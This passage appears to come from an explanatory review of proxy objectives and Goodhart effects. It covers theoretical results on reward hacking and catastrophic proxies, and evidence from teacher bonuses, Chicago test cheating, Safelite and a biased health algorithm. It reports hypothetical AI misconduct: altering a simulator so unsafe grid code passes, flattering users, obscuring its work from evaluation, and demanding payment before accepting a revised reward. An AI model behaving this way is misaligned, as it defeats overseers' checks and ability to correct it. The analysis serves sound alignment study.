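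He also defines two measures of the loss. The ideal loss is the best possible V minus the final V, and the actual loss is the starting V minus the final V. For the recommendation system, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9. If it were possible to pursue V directly, it would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 units of V to do that instead of optimising this proxy to the end.

### Holding the rest fixed, or revising the proxy

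One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to have the agent leave every unmeasured dimension unchanged. If P also values the measured dimensions just as V does, any gain in P is then an equal gain in V. In the recommendation example, this prevents the harm but also rules out any benefit, because the system has no spare resources at (1, 1, 7, 7) and the sum of revenue and engagement can rise only if diversity or well-being falls. It is also hard to stop an agent from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

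Their other remedy is for the principal to revise the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This does not help in the worst case, because an agent could destroy much of the diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before the first review. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it reduces unmeasured dimensions only as far as raising P requires. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for the principal to react.

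At each review, the principal puts into P the dimensions with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in V per unit of resources spent on a dimension. In the example, a dimension's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one, and small gains in P raise V. If the agent lowers diversity and well-being equally, the process reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all sensitivities are equal and V is 20.

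The agent might instead take everything it needs from diversity. At about (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7), three dimensions tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two, so the guarantee no longer holds, and V is 19.4. The principal can solve this by combining the remedies, putting the most and the least sensitive dimensions into P and having the agent hold all the others fixed. Here, the agent would trade some well-being for one of the other three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible state if V is concave (has no increasing returns) and the resource constraint is well behaved.

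Neth objects that the principal used a proxy because they lacked the knowledge this requires. They must be able to measure every dimension, since any of them may have to enter P at some stage, and to work out the sensitivities they must measure how V responds. He suggests a more modest rule of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. The principal then needs to know only whether V is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell if the harm appears late or has other possible causes.

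Revising the proxy also depends on the agent accepting the change. In human contracts, an agent who benefits from the old terms may demand payment to give them up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that people might likewise have to buy out a strategic AI system before it would accept a new reward.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents and conclude that reward hacking is "not a correctable bug". They start from five axioms:

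1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. When an agent can combine tools, each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of the pairs of tools.

The main result also needs an assumption about the agent's goals. It acts as if it gave each dimension this weight:

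measured dimension: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the dimension's weight in V and r is its weight in the reward. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward drives the agent, as opposed to goals the agent shares with the principal. The part with 1 − λ is like the work the builder would do without a bonus.

The distortion index is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by w. It is lowest, at 1 − λ, for unmeasured dimensions, so the agent puts too little effort into them. Wang and Huang think developers could estimate the index before releasing a system, because they can calculate how a reward model's score responds to each dimension. For example, if the reward model gives pleasing answers too high a score relative to accurate ones, developers could predict from the index that the agent will flatter its users.

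How much this matters depends on λ. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, but only one is measured. The value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and r and w are both 1. Ideally, half the effort would go to each.

| Alignment gap λ | Share of effort on the unmeasured dimension | V as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |

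Some loss is inevitable in this model, but at λ = 0.1 it is too small to notice. The loss is measured against the ideal use of the same effort, so it does not mean that the principal would be better off without the agent.

The assumptions that λ is above zero and that the reward gives no weight to unmeasured dimensions lead almost immediately to a loss. Wang and Huang defend the third axiom by pointing out that training would be useless if agents did not respond to evaluation. But an agent could respond to training by coming to share the principal's goals, and λ would then be close to zero. Whether training does this is an empirical question. The assumption of zero weight is also doubtful when one kind of effort improves several dimensions. For example, careful reasoning may improve both an answer's accuracy, which the evaluation measures, and its coherence, which it doesn't. Wang and Huang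 accept that such links reduce the distortion but argue that some remains.

A single overall score for everything the agent does avoids distortion if it responds to every dimension in the right proportions. V is itself a single number, and an agent rewarded with V would have no distortion. Wang and Huang argue that a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the program that produces it, but the number of scores in an evaluation does not determine how many dimensions they cover.

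The index also has a smaller problem. Wang and Huang state that an agent puts too much effort into a measured dimension exactly when its index is above 1. In the table, the measured dimension's index is 1 in every row, yet that dimension always receives more than half the effort, because it gets the effort taken from the other dimension. Developers should compare the dimensions' indices with one another instead of with 1.

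### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to predict that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as agents gain tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The number of pairs of tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions they can check approaches zero.

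That conclusion requires the distortion to grow whenever the share of unmeasured dimensions grows, which their main result does not establish. If the evaluation covered nothing, for example, all the agent's weights would be 1 − λ times the true ones, so it would divide its effort ideally.

To see what happens in between, suppose that half of all pairs of tools add a dimension, that developers can check 1.5 dimensions per tool, and that λ is 0.5. All dimensions are equally valuable, and value is again the square root of effort. The loss, as a share of the best possible V, depends on how the reward changes as the agent gains tools:

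| Tools | Dimensions | Dimensions checked | Loss if each checked dimension keeps a reward weight of 1 | Loss if a total reward weight equal to the number of dimensions goes to the checked ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 1.7% | 2% |
| 40 | 430 | 60 | 4.3% | 37% |
| 400 | 40,300 | 600 | 0.7% | 76% |

The loss in the fourth column rises and then falls because the few checked dimensions become a small part of everything the agent does. The last column supports the prediction because the reward puts more and more weight on each checked dimension. This weighting may be closer to how training works, since a coding agent's reward can depend entirely on a handful of tests however many tools it uses. But it is an extra assumption that the axioms do not imply.

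As a direct test, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model tool sets of different sizes and measuring quality on dimensions the evaluation leaves out. They also conjecture, without a complete proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would spend some of its effort making its work harder to evaluate.

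## Does a small error matter more when the optimiser is more capable?

An agent that maximises P brings about the single case with the highest score, so if P is wrong in that case, its accuracy elsewhere matters little. People usually judge a proxy by its average accuracy over many cases, which can hide such an error.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and an agent controls a switch for each, which can send the train straight on or make it turn. Unnecessary turns slow the trains, and if both turn, they crash.

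| Setting | V | P |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is accurate for three of the four settings, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. Setting the switches at random would cause a crash only a quarter of the time, and V would average 0.5.

A less capable agent may never find the outcome that P gets wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a million possible outcomes and P is right about all but one. The worst outcome has a V of 0 and a P of 1. For all the others P equals V, which is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The agent considers a random selection of outcomes and brings about the one with the highest P:

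| Outcomes considered | Chance of finding the bad one | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 |

Every row uses the same proxy, which is almost ideal for an agent that considers a thousand outcomes but no better than a random pick for one that considers half a million.

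The harm depends on the largest error rather than the average. If the proxy P is always within ε of the true value V, an agent that maximises P chooses an outcome whose V is at most 2ε below the best possible, however capable the agent is. This is because the chosen outcome has at least as high a P as the best outcome, and P can underrate the best outcome by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. An error that is small only on average may still be harmful, because it can consist of a huge mistake about something rare.

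### How accurate would a proxy have to be?

Cross and colleagues define a catastrophic proxy by what happens in the limit of optimisation. In their model, an optimiser starts with a probability distribution over states of the world, which it leaves unchanged if it has zero optimising power. As its power grows, the average value of the proxy, P, never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states with nearly the highest P. A proxy is η-catastrophic if the average value of the true objective, V, ends up at or below η for every such optimiser and every starting distribution that gives every state a non-zero probability. If η is the lowest value V can take, the proxy is simply called catastrophic.

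This definition is strict because it covers every optimiser, but it does not depend on how soon the harm begins. The proxy in the million-outcome example counts as catastrophic, even though most agents would do well with it.

Suppose developers can guarantee that P differs from V on at most a share β of all states, and that both lie between 0 and 1. For a finite world, Cross and colleagues prove two thresholds:

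- If V varies and no state is perfect (has a V of 1), a catastrophic proxy can meet the guarantee if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.
- If V takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy can meet it if and only if β is at least (number of perfect states + 1) divided by the number of states.

If no state is perfect, a single error can cause full catastrophe, because the proxy P can rate the worst state at 1. If some states are perfect, P must also underrate every one of them, since otherwise an optimiser might end up in a perfect state. In a world of 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, full catastrophe therefore takes 51 errors, and the developers are safe from it if P is wrong on less than 5.1% of states. A railway with 20 two-way switches has more than a million settings, and if none of them is perfect, an error on just one can cause full catastrophe.

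In a continuous world, no such guarantee is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues treat each state as a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and require only that P and V rarely differ by more than a small tolerance on a random sample of states. Some catastrophic proxy meets this requirement however small the tolerance and the permitted share of failures. They prove this by adding a thin spike to V at its worst state, and random sampling almost never hits the spike.

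In a world with many dimensions, the spike can be wide in every dimension and still fill very little of the space. With 100 dimensions, a region that covers half the range of each one takes up less than one part in 10^30 of the total volume. If developers knew which state was worst, testing it directly would help a little. A fully catastrophic proxy would fail the test, but proxies that lead to states almost as bad could still pass.

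Their third result covers the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left open, in which a proxy includes everything the principal cares about but makes the wrong trade-offs. P and V both rise with every dimension. If the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if V is at or below η somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where one dimension can rise only if another falls. In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but some proxy that rises with both is highest where the agent gives up all satisfaction to serve more meals.

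That theorem doesn't limit how wrong the trade-offs can be. Suppose V is meals plus satisfaction, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Giving meals 10% too much weight then lowers V by about 0.1% from its maximum, while giving them ten times the correct weight lowers it by 23%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but an argument that misaligned systems will disempower humanity requires misalignment in a much stronger sense.

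### Would training find a catastrophic proxy?

All three results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that developers are likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simple functions higher probability, since trained models tend towards them, but each function's probability would then depend heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

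*But exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that learned values may be slightly wrong without destroying everything people care about. It draws an analogy with faces. Someone who writes down what a face looks like might forget the nostrils, but a modern machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face usually still looks very much like a face.

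The analogy works better for typical outputs than for extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a reward model showed that learned proxies can contain large errors that ordinary samples rarely reveal. But the attack produced nonsense that was useless, not the worst possible text, so the experiment is stronger evidence that optimisers find errors than that errors lead to the worst outcome.

### Catastrophe without malice

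*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues against using the worst possible outcome as the benchmark. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals, but much less than if they set out to torture them. An AI system with the wrong goal would probably also do harm as a by-product, so its results should be better than those of an equally capable system whose goal was to hurt people.

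They use two other reference points. The baseline value is the V that results if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the V of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, filling the world with random blocks would be an example. The city would be gone, but the blocks would be very unlikely to form something the players detest. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree d, between 0 and 1, if

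V ≤ d × orthogonal value + (1 − d) × baseline value

In one worked example, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers V to 3.9 undoes half of what people had achieved. A robot that knocks over a vase also lowers V below the baseline, but only slightly.

Marklund and colleagues treat V as random, along with how the environment works and the state it starts in. This makes sense even if nobody's preferences are random. Designers may be able to write down what they want given enough time, but until they do, they are uncertain which specification is right.

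### How much a safe proxy has to contain

The same researchers have used this kind of randomness to work out how much information about V a proxy must contain before a capable agent can safely maximise the proxy. The result is an average over many possible versions of V, so it does not depend on picking the worst proxy that could pass a test.

Mutual information, I(V; P), measures in bits how much knowing P reduces uncertainty about V. Suppose eight outcomes are each independently good or bad with equal probability, so V contains 8 bits. If P correctly records three of the outcomes and nothing about the rest, I(V; P) is 3 bits, and if P is unrelated to V, it is zero.

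In the model, the designer writes P before knowing which outcomes will turn out to be attainable. The agent does know, and it maximises the average P. If V is at most 1 and independent across outcomes, and what is attainable is unrelated to V, then an average V of at least t requires

I(V; P) ≥ (1/q) × D(t, b)

D(t, b) = t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

Here b is the average V of outcomes picked without regard to what people want, plus half the standard deviation of V among them. D(t, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome is at most q, so 1/q is large when the designer cannot predict what will be possible.

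A special case shows why the two factors multiply:

1. Each outcome is safe (V = 1) with a small probability s, and otherwise unsafe (V = 0).
2. Chance sorts the outcomes into L groups, and only one group, also picked by chance, turns out to be attainable.
3. The agent brings about the outcome with the highest P in that group.

The designer does not know which group the agent will face, so P must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. If P contained no information about V, the top outcome in a group would be safe with probability s. Raising that probability to t takes at least D(t, s) bits. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe outcomes in the next, so the designer has to supply these bits L times.

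If one outcome in a million is safe, there are a thousand groups, and the required success rate is 90%, P must contain about 17.5 bits per group, or about 17,500 in total. If P contained only 5,000 bits, the agent would reach a safe outcome less than 30% of the time.

An agent that knows nothing about V could easily do better than that, because most simple or random behaviour leaves the world roughly as it is, and people have already made it fairly good. The researchers imagine an AI system that writes software for a power grid. A system that acted at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. A highly competent system rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could correct the reward once they noticed, but they cannot list every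 such failure in advance.

How prohibitive the bound is depends on numbers that nobody has measured. The researchers suggest that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work, meaning the full record of its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts the bits needed to find some safe outcome, not to write one out in full. If one record in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one, however long the records are. D would reach terabytes only if safe records were astronomically rare, which could be the case if nearly all possible records are gibberish.

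Developers' explicit feedback provides limited information about V. A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million comparisons supply at most a million bits. Pre-training text contains far more information, but it is unclear how much of it concerns what people want.

### What if the proxy generalises?

The assumption that V is independent across outcomes is harder to accept. It implies that a designer who discovers that one plan is dangerous learns nothing about a nearly identical plan. Reward models are useful because they can score answers that were not in their training data, and this works only if similar answers tend to have related values.

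The researchers partly relax the assumption. They divide outcomes into cells, with V constant within each cell and independent between cells. The bound still holds, but q is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a cell, which may be much higher than the chance of attaining a single outcome. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the agent can bring about either every outcome in a cell or none of them, grouping leaves q unchanged.

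That reply depends on how strongly attainability is correlated across the outcomes in a cell. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in 1,000, and let q be the probability that the agent can attain at least one of them. If the outcomes are all attainable together or not at all, 1/q is 1,000. If they are independent, q is about 63% and 1/q falls to about 1.6.

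The extension also does not allow any generalisation between cells. If V were a weighted sum of 50 known features, and 10 bits were enough to specify each weight, 500 bits would describe V completely, no matter how many outcomes there were. Human values are surely not that simple, but they are not independent across every kind of situation either. The researchers leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. The bound therefore shows that safe specification requires a lot of information when little generalises, but it does not settle how much a trained reward model would need.

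### A little optimisation can still help

A companion theorem, which the researchers call Goldilocks' law, concerns agents with limited optimisation. The agent starts from an equal mix of the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about V, a policy being a rule for how to act. It then maximises

λ × (average P) − (KL divergence from the starting mix)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. If the policies in the mix sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount raises V above its starting value at some positive λ.

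The proof uses a proxy P equal to a small multiple of V plus independent noise. As λ rises from zero, V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of V and P across the policies in the mix, averaged over the designer's uncertainty. This covariance is positive for this proxy, so a little optimisation helps, although much stronger optimisation may be disastrous.

A badly chosen proxy may not help even at first. In the railway example, with all four settings equally likely at the start, the covariance is −0.01. Under the same kind of limited optimisation, V falls from 0.5 to 0.49 at λ = 1 and to 0.26 at λ = 10. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, a limitation that Cross and colleagues' results share in the other direction. It doesn't give the size of the gain or a practical way to find the right λ.

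### Mistaking means for ends

Some errors in P come from the way people teach goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she does so for her health, an assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables has mistaken a means for an end. It will cook more vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

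Their main example has three states, and V is the average reward per step over a long period:

- In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.
- At the stepping stone the reward is −1, and the agent can stay or move on.
- At the goal the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best policy is to keep moving, which gives an average of 0.97 because the agent spends most of its time trying to leave the common state. Now suppose P is correct except that it rewards the stepping stone with M/20, or 5. Under P, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round the cycle earns about 1. An agent that maximises P therefore stays at the stepping stone forever, and V is −1, the lowest possible. An agent that flipped a coin to decide whether to stay or move would average 0.48.

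The proxy's error is small compared with the reward of 100 at the goal, but large compared with 0.97, the best average the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the three-state world. If P gives any fixed share of its weight to the future reward a state can lead to, then maximising P produces the worst possible V once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

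Common methods of learning rewards can cause this confusion. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where each clip ends, and may prefer the one that leaves the agent with better prospects. Marklund and colleagues show that if the clips are single steps from the same state and the person judges them in this way, the method learns the prospects instead of the rewards, even with unlimited data. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of both.

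Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model rewarded it for being about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves and brings the system no more reward, so the system might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

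An environment is vulnerable when the agent can rarely revisit the states that matter most but can easily revisit promising states that are themselves worth less than average. Even then, rewarding progress need not do harm. A long-established method rewards the agent for changes in its prospects instead of their level, so the agent gets no reward for standing still on the ladder. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too narrow for real systems.

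### Do real systems maximise a fixed objective?

The results about catastrophe assume that P stays fixed while the agent gets better at pursuing it. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal summary by Cross and colleagues, presents their work as a model of systems that developers align once and then release without further correction. If developers keep updating the objective as they watch the agent act, they do not have to foresee every situation at the start. The work on the information bound suggests this as a remedy but does not establish when it would be enough.

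They also acknowledge that current AI systems may not fit the assumption. Developers usually stop training early and release the model with its parameters frozen, so the model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, but the theorems do not show whether it does.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up a greater share of larger models' errors in some experiments and a smaller share in others, so Hägele and colleagues doubt that scale alone will make errors consistent. They expect AI failures to be more like industrial accidents than the sustained pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that fails in this way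 would not meet the theorems' requirement that it reliably reach the outcome with the highest P, but its accidents could still be serious.

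## How large is the gap in schools, public services and firms?

To measure the gap between P and V, researchers need a second measure of what the principal wants, one that carries no reward. In a school it might be an exam that doesn't affect teachers' pay, and in a company it might be profit. It only approximates V, but people have much less reason to distort it. Without a second measure, nobody can tell whether a rise in P came from better work or from fraud.

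### Two trials of teacher bonuses

In 1998 a Dutch charity began offering prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya. It chose the schools at random from 100 that the education ministry considered in need of help. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, went to all upper-grade teachers in the winning schools. P was the school's average score on the district exams. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the formula gave absent pupils very low marks.

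*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with the other 50. In the second year, P was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. (A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.) On separate exams that the charity wrote, the estimated effect was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.11. The dropout rate did not change, and teachers still missed about a fifth of school days. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no difference.

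Most of the rise in P came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Pupils had to pay a fee of about $2, and many did not take part. Across the seven subjects, the formula gave an absent pupil an average of 13 points, while those who sat the exam averaged 38. The programme raised the share of pupils sitting it by 7 percentage points and raised scores by 1.7 points. About 59% of pupils sat the exam and the standard deviation was 12.2 points, so the two contributions to P were

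more pupils: 0.07 × (38 − 13) / 12.2 = 0.14

better scores: 0.59 × 1.7 / 12.2 = 0.08

Getting one more pupil of average ability to sit the exam added 25 points to the school's total, about as much as if 15 pupils had each improved by 1.7 points. The rule against excluding weak pupils had given teachers an easy way to raise P. In the year after the prizes ended, P was no longer significantly higher in these schools.

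A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had better results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools. In 100 of them, each teacher's bonus depended on how much that teacher's own pupils improved in maths and language. In another 100, all the teachers shared a bonus based on the whole school's improvement, and the last 100 had no bonuses. The rate was 500 rupees (then about $11) per percentage point of improvement.

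After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although those subjects carried no bonus. The gains in maths and especially language accounted for these other gains, so the schools had probably not changed how they taught science and social studies. Pupils also did better on questions that tested a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way, which are harder to drill. In a parallel trial, other schools received an extra teacher or a grant for materials. The bonuses cost about a quarter less than these and raised scores more than twice as much.

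*Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) covers schools selected by lottery to keep their teacher bonuses for five years. Pupils who spent all of primary school under individual bonuses outscored pupils in schools without bonuses by 0.54 standard deviations in maths, 0.35 in language, 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies. These figures come from a single year group, and over half of its original pupils had left or missed the final tests. The share of pupils missing was similar in schools with and without bonuses, which makes a serious bias less likely.

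After two years, the shared bonuses had raised maths and language scores by 0.15, compared with 0.28 for individual bonuses, and after five years their effect was not statistically significant. From the second year on, pupils in schools with shared bonuses did better than the comparison group only on questions that had appeared in earlier tests. The Kenyan prizes also depended on the whole school's results, and raised district exam scores by 0.14. Much of the difference between the two countries may therefore be due to the difference between individual and shared rewards.

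### Cheating in Chicago

Teachers in Chicago had much more control over the measure than those in India. Chicago pupils took a multiple-choice test each May, and staff erased stray marks and darkened faint ones before the answer sheets left the school. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in the answers of pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000.

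Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. The first was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then rose unusually little, or fell, in the next. The second was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs were only weakly related in most classrooms, but large swings in scores became sharply more common among classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in 4 to 5% of classrooms each year.

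The true figure is probably higher. When they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class to simulate cheating, their method caught it less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by the same amount.

In spring 2002 the school district let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the normal test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average gain in reading since the previous year, in points on the test's standard scale:

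| Classrooms | Gain on the normal test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain only | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the classrooms most likely to have cheated, more than half of the apparent gain was error. Pupils there still made nearly as much progress as the city average of 14.3. Pupils in the second row made much less, which fits Jacob and Levitt's guess that some weak teachers cheat to hide poor results. The gains in the third row were real as far as a test can show, but a retest that removes the effect of cheating does not remove the effect of drilling.

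Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996 the district put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began holding back pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum. By Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, about 1.1% of classrooms cheated on any given subject test. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised that rate by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points. The rate did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average, where either penalty was unlikely.

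### Testing a measure for distortion

Jacob and Levitt could search for fraud because they had every pupil's answers. An organisation's records are rarely so detailed, and many ways of inflating a measure are legal. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, two economists, faced this problem when they studied a US federal job-training programme. The government rewarded local training agencies for their trainees' results, and the agencies had some choice over when to report those results. For example, an agency that had already met its employment target for the year could report its unemployed trainees at once without risking the award.

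*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that such timing had a negative effect on the programme's true goal.

They also devised a general test that does not require knowing how people manipulate a measure. As Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, explain, it has three steps:

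1. Estimate how closely P and V are associated while P carries no reward.
2. Estimate the association again after the reward begins.
3. If the association has weakened, infer that the reward distorts behaviour.

The test uses changes in a measure's correlation with V, so it avoids the mistake of judging the measure by its past correlation. *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), the working-paper version, reports evidence from a public organisation that is consistent with gaming, though the support is not strong.

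The test can miss some gaming. Suppose V and the error in P each have a variance of 1 across agencies, so the slope that predicts V from P is 0.5. If agencies inflate P once rewards begin, by amounts that have a variance of 2 and are unrelated to V, the slope falls to 0.25 and the test detects the distortion. But the slope stays at 0.5 if every agency inflates P by the same amount, so the test doesn't detect that gaming.

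The slope can also fall without any gaming. If the reward leads the weakest agencies to improve and the variance of V falls to 0.5, the slope drops to 1/3. Researchers should therefore also check whether the average level of V has changed.

### Piece rates at Safelite

The best-known example of a simple measure that worked comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. According to a Harvard Business School case study, *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, its chief executive complained that installers, who needed an hour to fit a windscreen, spent only two and a half hours of an eight-hour day fitting them. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay workers for each unit of output.

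Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44%. Profits also rose, so both P (the number of windscreens) and a reasonable measure of V improved. The company had made the change for its own reasons and Lazear had no randomised comparison, so the figure is less certain than those from the teacher trials. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 20 to 36%, depending on which other influences the calculation allowed for.

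MIT Sloan's teaching slides *Safelight Autoglass* attribute about half of the gain to the same people working harder and the other half to the company attracting better workers. The second half benefits Safelite, but some of it may be a loss to the firms those workers would otherwise have joined.

Piece rates give installers a reason to rush. At Safelite, however, poor work was easy to detect, and a computer system traced each job to its installer. According to Living Economics, a teaching website, installers had to fix their own bad jobs at their own expense. Many employers cannot enforce quality this way. *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* attributes the decline of piece rates in American factories to firms making a wider variety of products to stricter standards, with the same workers doing both easily observed tasks and hard-to-observe ones.

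### Health costs as a stand-in for need

A proxy can fail badly even if nobody responds to it. In the 2010s, American hospitals and insurers used commercial algorithms to choose which chronically ill patients would get specially trained nurses and extra appointments. V was the patient's need for care. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the designers of one widely used algorithm measured need by past spending, a common choice.

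Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm, which predicted costs, underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

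A modest error can have an effect this large because the programmes select from the top of the distribution. Suppose illness follows the same standard normal distribution in two groups, but spending reflects illness exactly in one group and is half a standard deviation too low in the other. A programme that accepts everyone with a score above 0 takes 50% of the first group and 31% of the second. A programme that accepts only scores above 2 takes 2.3% and 0.6%, so a member of the first group is nearly four times as likely to get a place.

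The algorithm might still have predicted costs accurately. A developer who checked it only against later spending would have found nothing wrong, since the error was in the choice of what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with direct signs of illness, and they proposed no longer using cost as the proxy.

### What separates success from failure

The size of the reward does not explain the pattern. A Kenyan prize was worth 2 to 4% of a teacher's annual salary, and the Indian bonuses averaged about 3%. Chicago's policies offered teachers no bonus, and during the period the district did not carry out its threat to replace the staff of any elementary school on probation, yet cheating still rose in weak classes. Safelite tied pay directly to output and made more money. Baker's model implies roughly this pattern, because a stronger incentive produces more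 of whatever effort raises P, whether or not that effort is useful.

Ease of manipulation fits the cases better. In India, outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress or, in the second year, as having lost ground. Researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and disqualified those involved. In Chicago, cheating was about 50% more likely in classes whose own teachers gave the test. Kenya's prize formula was open to much milder manipulation, but that manipulation was enough to account for most of the rise in P.

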